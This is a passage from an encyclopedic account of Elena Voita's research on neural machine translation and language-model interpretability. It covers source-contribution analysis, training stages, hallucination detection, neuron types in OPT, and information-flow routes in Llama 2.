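The exact proportions call for some caution because the method approximates attention and some other operations. The researchers also chose to ignore negative contributions after seeing unreasonable patterns in heat maps made with the alternative. In a later talk, Voita said she was mainly interested in how contributions change between conditions. Such comparisons are safer because the same approximations apply to both conditions.

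In one comparison, the researchers varied the amount of training data from 1 million to 30 million English-French sentence pairs. With more data, the source contribution generally rose. It also became more concentrated on a few source tokens, as measured by the entropy of the tokens' shares. Models trained on more data therefore seem to depend more on the source and use it more selectively.

The researchers also gave the model prefixes from unrelated sentences. Even one wrong token made the source contribution drop at every later position. The likely cause is exposure bias, which arises because the model is trained only on correct prefixes but in use has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Minimum risk training avoids this by training the model on whole translations that it generates itself. Of the models they compared, the one trained this way kept the highest source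 contribution after a random prefix.

*Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) describes another way to measure the two contributions, which is to add random noise to the source or the prefix and record how much the probability of the output varies. This method needs no rules for dividing relevance, but its results may depend on the kind of noise.

### The order in which translation models learn

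During training, the source contribution first fell, then rose, and then hardly changed. The fall suggested that the model was learning to write in the target language before it learned to translate. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) tested this in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering* by examining the translations that models produced at different points in training. They looked for the three abilities named in the title, which statistical translation systems had handled in separate components.

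The model learned target-language fluency first. For the first 500 training steps, an English-Russian model produced only the ten most frequent tokens. It then moved on to common pairs and longer phrases, still with little connection to the source. For a while, simple language models that count short word sequences scored its output much higher than human translations because it consisted of such common phrases. In her 2021 blog post *NMT Training through the Lens of SMT*, Voita follows one English sentence about "six months of construction works". The German output starts as one repeated token, grows into stock phrases, and only later includes words related to the source.

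Next, the model learned to translate word by word. The source contribution and BLEU both rose quickly, and BLEU was already good after 20,000 steps, a quarter of the main training run. But the translations mostly kept the word order of the source. Where Russian required a different order, the model sometimes left a word out, such as "configuration" in "axis configuration".

Reordering took the longest to learn. The researchers matched the words of each source sentence with those of its translation and counted the swaps of neighbouring words needed to turn one order into the other. Between steps 40,000 and 80,000, BLEU rose by only 0.4, while the reordering became considerably more complex. It kept changing after BLEU had levelled off, so stopping training at that point would produce a model that followed English word order too closely.

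The stages overlap, and their boundaries are approximate. They appeared in the same order in English-German and English-Russian, and in three kinds of network: the standard Transformer, an older recurrent network, and a Transformer that treats translation as language modelling. The last scored less than 2 BLEU below the standard Transformer but reordered words much less. *Assessing the Bilingual Knowledge Learned by Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) supports part of the result with a different method. Its models quickly learned phrase pairs with matching word order and one-to-one translations, and learned complex pairs more slowly. Language pairs with very different word order, such as English and Japanese, would be a harder test.

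Voita and her co-authors found a use for translations from early in training. Some systems save time by predicting all the words of a sentence at once, and they work better when trained on simple translations from an ordinary model. Developers normally use a fully trained model for this, which here meant 200,000 training steps. After 40,000 steps, the same model's translations were almost as good by BLEU and closer to the source in word order. Training on them improved the faster system by 1.1 BLEU.

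### Her reasons for analysing models

In January 2021, Voita discussed three of these studies on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, according to Metacast's *#039* (2021). She explains her reasons for this kind of research most fully in *Neural Machine Translation Inside Out*, a written version of one of her talks. She writes that people told statistical translation models how to do the task, whereas neural models do it well and people have to ask how.

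Voita was interested in the 2018 pronoun model because part of the network had learned to match pronouns with nouns without being trained to. She writes that the model also brought some improvement in quality, "but this is not what we care about". She doesn't claim that such findings fully explain a network, which she considers hard to do, and she calls finding one component with a recognisable role a "consolation prize".

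Voita thinks that analysis can lead to better systems. Her examples include models in which researchers replaced some attention heads with fixed, simple functions, and the use of source contributions to compare training methods. She is wary of conclusions drawn from a few striking cases. Researchers had published attention maps in which hallucinating models seemed to ignore the source, but she calls this evidence "rather anecdotal" because it came from a couple of examples and the patterns differed even for the same type of model.

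## Translation errors and language models: Lisbon and Meta AI

During her PhD, Voita found that a translation model relies less on the source sentence after receiving an unrelated prefix. This suggested a way to recognise hallucinations, but she had caused the failure herself by supplying the prefix. In three papers published in 2023, she and new co-authors in Lisbon and at Meta studied hallucinations that models produced on their own.

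### Finding real hallucinations

Hallucinations are rare in normal use, so earlier researchers usually induced them by corrupting the input or the training data. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Nuno Guerreiro, Elena Voita and André Martins instead trained an ordinary German-English Transformer and had it translate about 1.3 million clean sentences it had not seen in training. Guerreiro and Martins were at Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, and the paper lists Voita under the University of Edinburgh.

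The three researchers ran a range of detectors on the translations and picked out 3,415 suspicious ones, which professional translators then labelled. Even in this selection, 60 per cent were correct. Only 294, or 9 per cent, were hallucinations, and the rest had less serious errors. The hallucinations were of three types:

- **Fully detached (118)** translations have nothing to do with the source. A sentence about opening the windows and enjoying the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
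- **Strongly detached (90)** translations keep a trace of the source. A complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel in the centre of Stockholm.
- **Oscillatory (86)** translations repeat themselves, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

The best detector that needed no human translation for comparison was also the simplest. It is the average log-probability that the model gave to its own words:

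Seq-Logprob = (1/L) × Σₖ log P(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, x)

L is the number of tokens in the translation y, and x is the source sentence. A low value means that the model had low confidence in its translation. The model already computes these probabilities when it translates, so the detector needs almost no extra computation. It did about as well as COMET, a neural quality score that compares a translation with a human one. A version of COMET that doesn't use a human translation missed most of the hallucinations because it did not score them much lower than milder errors.

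The new data also supported Voita's doubts about attention maps. Nearly all the translations in which most of the model's attention went to the end-of-sentence marker were correct, although many researchers believed this pattern meant the model was hallucinating. The study labelled only translations that at least one detector had scored among the worst, so it cannot show how many hallucinations all of the detectors missed.

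Guerreiro and colleagues also tried to repair the translations. For each of 200 translations flagged using log-probability, they generated ten alternatives while randomly switching off parts of the network (Monte Carlo dropout), then kept the one that scored best on the reference-free version of COMET. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 per cent, and the share of hallucinations fell by two-thirds. Most hallucinations thus seem to arise by chance during generation, since a slightly altered copy of the same network could translate the sentence correctly. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair.

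### Source contribution as a warning sign

At Meta, Voita returned to her idea that a hallucinating model makes too little use of the source. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022), Dale, Voita, Loïc Barrault and Marta Costa-jussà tested it on the Lisbon data. They measured the source contribution with ALTI+, which needs less computation than the attribution method in Voita's doctoral work. Costa-jussà had developed ALTI+ with Javier Ferrando, who later worked with Voita on language models. The team averaged the source contribution over all the words of a translation and treated a low average as a warning of hallucination.

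They set each detector to catch 90 per cent of the hallucinations and measured its precision, the share of flagged translations that were hallucinations. For comparison, they included LaBSE, a separate multilingual model that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning.

| Detector | Precision, fully detached only (%) | Precision, all hallucinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | 31.0 | 13.9 |
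| Source contribution | 67.4 | 12.5 |
| LaBSE | 70.3 | 25.9 |

For fully detached hallucinations, source contribution was more than twice as precise as log-probability. It raised one false alarm for every two real cases it detected, while log-probability raised more than two for every one. Across all hallucinations, source contribution did slightly worse than log-probability, probably because an average over the whole translation makes a problem that affects only some of the words harder to detect.

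Source contribution also helped the team choose among alternative translations. Human annotators judged 20 per cent of 200 original translations correct, compared with 49 per cent after the team chose replacements by source contribution and 56 per cent after it used LaBSE. A separate group at the University of Maryland, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), also built a detector from token contributions in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. It beat several other methods on both English-Chinese and German-English, which supports the approach.

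### HalOmi and the limits of one language pair

German and English are closely related and have plenty of training data. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) tested the detectors more widely, using translations in 18 directions from NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages. They paired English with five languages that have a lot of training data, such as Arabic and Russian, and three that have little: Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. They also included Spanish and Yoruba, a pair for which the model had seen no direct translations in training. Professional translators marked both hallucinations and omissions, where the translation leaves out source content.

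Recent papers, including the team's own, had reported detectors that beat log-probability, but across HalOmi's 18 translation directions log-probability was the most consistent of these methods. A detector based on unusual attention patterns, which Guerreiro and others had found effective on German-English, did little better than chance. HalOmi's scores combine hallucinations of every severity, so they do not directly retest the earlier finding of doubled precision on fully detached ones.

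Detection was also harder in languages with little data. The best detector correctly ranked two translations whose errors differed in severity 89 per cent of the time in well-resourced language pairs, but only 79 per cent in the others. Most methods that relied on a separate model did much worse in the low-resource pairs, presumably because those models had been trained on little text in these languages. An exception was BLASER 2.0-QE, which uses sentence representations trained on many languages.

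Source contribution remained useful for other tasks. Measuring how much the model had used each source word was the best way to detect omissions. Source contribution also beat log-probability at finding individual hallucinated words, and combining the two worked better still. Dale and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is small and that all its translations come from a single model. Later researchers have still used it as a test set. *OTTAWA* (2024), which detects errors by matching words in the source sentence to words in the translation, compares its results on HalOmi with those of both log-probability and source contribution.

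### Semantic drift

Language models also make things up, although they have no source sentence to ignore. In *Know When To Stop* (2024), Spataru, Hambro, Voita and Nicola Cancedda had Meta's Llama 2 write 500 short biographies and checked each fact. The model tended to state correct facts first and false ones later, which they called semantic drift. To measure this, they found the point in each biography that best separated true facts from false ones, then averaged the share of true facts before it and the share of false facts after it. The largest Llama 2 model scored about 0.8 out of 1. Choosing the best point inflates the score, so they also compared it with scores for random orderings of the same facts. The drift was statistically significant in over 40 per cent of the biographies.

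Stopping early made the text more accurate but much shorter. One stopping rule raised the share of correct facts from 45 to 70 per cent but cut the average number of facts from 44 to 5. Generating several versions of each sentence and keeping the most consistent one raised accuracy to 53 per cent and shortened the text only slightly. Letting the model consult an external question-answering system once per biography did not help.

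### Neurons in OPT

In 2023 Voita also began to study how large language models work internally. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Christoforos Nalmpantis worked at Meta, and Ferrando was an intern there from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona.

OPT uses the ReLU activation function, so the researchers could count a neuron as active whenever its output was not zero. They loaded one layer at a time, so even the largest model needed only a single graphics processor.

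Dead neurons are those that stayed inactive throughout a test on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, court opinions and computer code. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70 per cent of the neurons were dead. They occurred only in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Some may respond to patterns so rare that the test data did not contain them.

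Token detectors respond to between one and five tokens, usually forms of the same word. To qualify, a neuron had to be active at least 95 per cent of the time when one of its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95 per cent of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2 per cent of its 2.4 million feed-forward neurons. Together they covered over 10,000 tokens, and each layer covered mostly different ones. The researchers found similar patterns for sequences of two and three tokens.

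Positional neurons respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of which token it is. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons were each active over certain ranges of positions, and together they covered the whole 2,048-token input. Models with 6.7 billion parameters or more had no neurons with this regular on-and-off pattern, and seemed to track exact position less closely.

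### How a neuron removes information

To interpret the fixed pattern that an active neuron adds to a token's representation, the researchers compared it with the vector that the model uses to score each possible next token:

change in the score of token w = a × (v · u_w)

Here a is the neuron's output, v is its pattern and u_w is the scoring vector for token w. The dot product v · u_w is positive if the two vectors point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. Since a is positive whenever the neuron is active, a negative dot product lowers the token's score.

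Earlier researchers had looked mainly at the tokens with the highest products, but Voita and her co-authors also looked at those with the lowest. One neuron that detects "school" and its variants promotes words that might follow it, such as "district", and suppresses "school" itself. Over 80 per cent of the token detectors had patterns pointing away from the tokens that triggered them.

Voita's 2019 study showed that a left-to-right language model gradually loses information about the current token. One possible explanation was that new information buries the old, but these neurons suggest that training also produced parts of the model that remove some of it. The evidence is indirect because the formula gives only a neuron's immediate effect on the scores, and for a neuron in an early layer, many later computations can change the result. Switching off the detectors and measuring how much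 information about the token survived would be a stronger test.

### Models without ReLU

The counting method does not carry over directly to most newer models. GPT-2 and Llama use smoother activation functions, whose outputs are rarely exactly zero. A researcher would have to choose a cutoff below which a neuron counts as inactive, and the number of dead neurons would depend on that cutoff. The 350-million-parameter OPT model also uses ReLU but had no dead neurons. This seems to be because it normalizes, or rescales, the representation after each block instead of before it.

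The kinds of neurons found in OPT carry over to other models better than their counts do. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares models trained from five different random starting points by correlating their neurons' outputs, a method that does not require any outputs to be zero. Between 1 and 5 per cent of neurons responded consistently to the same inputs across models, and most of these had a clear interpretation. Some make a particular set of next tokens more or less likely, much like the neurons in OPT that promote or suppress tokens. The evidence for Llama 3 is weaker. *Exploring vocabulary alignment of neurons in Llama-3.2-1B*, an informal blog post, describes neurons that respond strongly to one token, such as "Android", but these neurons may also respond to other tokens.

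Later work has also found neurons that fit none of Voita's categories. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, describes "entropy neurons", which make a model more or less confident by changing the scale of its final normalization. Looking only at which tokens a neuron promotes or suppresses could miss this role.

### Information flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) identifies which neurons and heads mattered for a particular prediction, which a list of neuron types does not show. It treats a Transformer's computation as a graph in which each node is a token's representation at some layer and each edge is an operation that carries information from one representation to another. The program starts at the representation from which the model predicts the next token. It calculates how much each incoming edge contributed, keeps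 the edges whose contribution exceeds a threshold, and repeats the process from the nodes at their other ends until it reaches the input.

Each representation y is a sum of incoming vectors z₁, z₂ and so on. The importance of a vector depends on how close it is to the sum:

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, suppose (4, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0) add up to (4, 2). Their proximities are 5, 2 and 0, so their importances are about 0.71, 0.29 and 0. The last vector has an importance of 0 even though it changed the result. The method can therefore miss parts of a model that work by cancelling information, including neurons like those Voita had just found in OPT.

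Most researchers studying such routes, often called circuits, had used activation patching, which involves running the model on two contrasting sentences, copying an internal value from one run into the other, and measuring how much the prediction changes. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The contrasting sentence has three different names, so the model can't use the repetition of "John" to find the answer. Patching each part of the model in turn shows which parts it uses to solve the task.

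Patching takes a new run for every part of the model, and someone has to write the contrasting sentences. Ferrando and Voita's method works on any text and needs only one run per sentence, so it took 5 seconds on 50 examples of this task, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. In GPT-2 Small, it found largely the same attention heads as patching had, plus others that were also important for the contrasting sentences.

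The two researchers also argue that patching results depend too much on the choice of contrast. In another task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a larger number. Earlier researchers used a year ending in 01 as the contrast, but the model still has to avoid 00 in that case, so the same heads remained important. When the contrast was a year ending in 00, these heads became less important.

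Although patching is slower, it gives causal evidence because it involves changing the model and observing the effect. That evidence holds only relative to the chosen contrast. Attribution divides up a computation that has already happened, so it does not show what the model would have done without a given part. The two methods agree on two tasks in a small model, which is encouraging, but the paper has no similar check for its findings on Llama 2.

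### What they found in Llama 2

In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, attention heads that mainly take information from the previous token were almost always among the most important in their layers. Voita had found the same in translation encoders in 2019, when she pruned most of the heads. Another important group of heads in Llama 2 joined the pieces of words that the tokenizer had split. In the Llama 2 study, Voita and Ferrando defined a head's role by the information it passed on rather than by its attention weights, which can be misleading.

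Other heads were specialised. Those most important for addition were among the least important on ordinary web text, and others were important for computer code or for languages other than English. Some were active for addition but not subtraction, or the reverse. Ferrando and Voita found no heads dedicated to a single non-English language, perhaps because Llama 2 was trained on too little text in each.

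They also noticed that the first full stop in a text often passed through most of the network almost unchanged. When processing later tokens, the model then used it like the marker that opens a text. This happened even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation such as "St.", and they suggested checking whether it causes mistakes.

### The LM Transparency Tool

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024), which Ferrando and Voita co-authored, turned the method into an interactive program. A user picks a predicted token and sees a graph of its most important routes. Clicking on a connection shows which attention heads were responsible, and clicking on a feed-forward block shows which neurons contributed most. The tool also lists the tokens that each part promoted or suppressed.

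The tool ranks neurons by contribution and does not check whether their output is zero, so it also works with models that do not use ReLU. It supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and the team tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters. Tufanov and colleagues suggest using it to find parts that amplify bias, or to check whether a model calculates an answer or has memorized it, but they do not report trying either use.

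### Later use and alternatives

Some researchers have used information flow routes alongside patching. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of how language models process different languages, describes the method as useful because it needs no contrasting sentences, but notes that it tends to find larger and more generic circuits. Results from the two methods were generally consistent on the study's main claims. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), which follows how the parts of a model change during training, also cites Ferrando and Voita's paper.

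Newer tools still let users explore a graph, but often change what it is built from. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, class the LM Transparency Tool as an interface for experts and aim to build one for a wider audience. The nodes of their graph are features learned by a second network, which is trained to reproduce the model's internal activity with fewer active units. Another AI model generates a written explanation of the graph. Switching off the features and paths they had identified changed the model's predictions much more than switching off random ones. Ferrando and Voita's Llama 2 results lack this kind of causal check.

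The field's priorities have shifted too. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) describes a common criticism that interpretability research gives developers too little they can act on. Most of the 138 researchers and practitioners surveyed for the paper nevertheless thought NLP would have progressed more slowly without interpretability research. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains why his team now judges its methods by how well they do on practical safety tasks.
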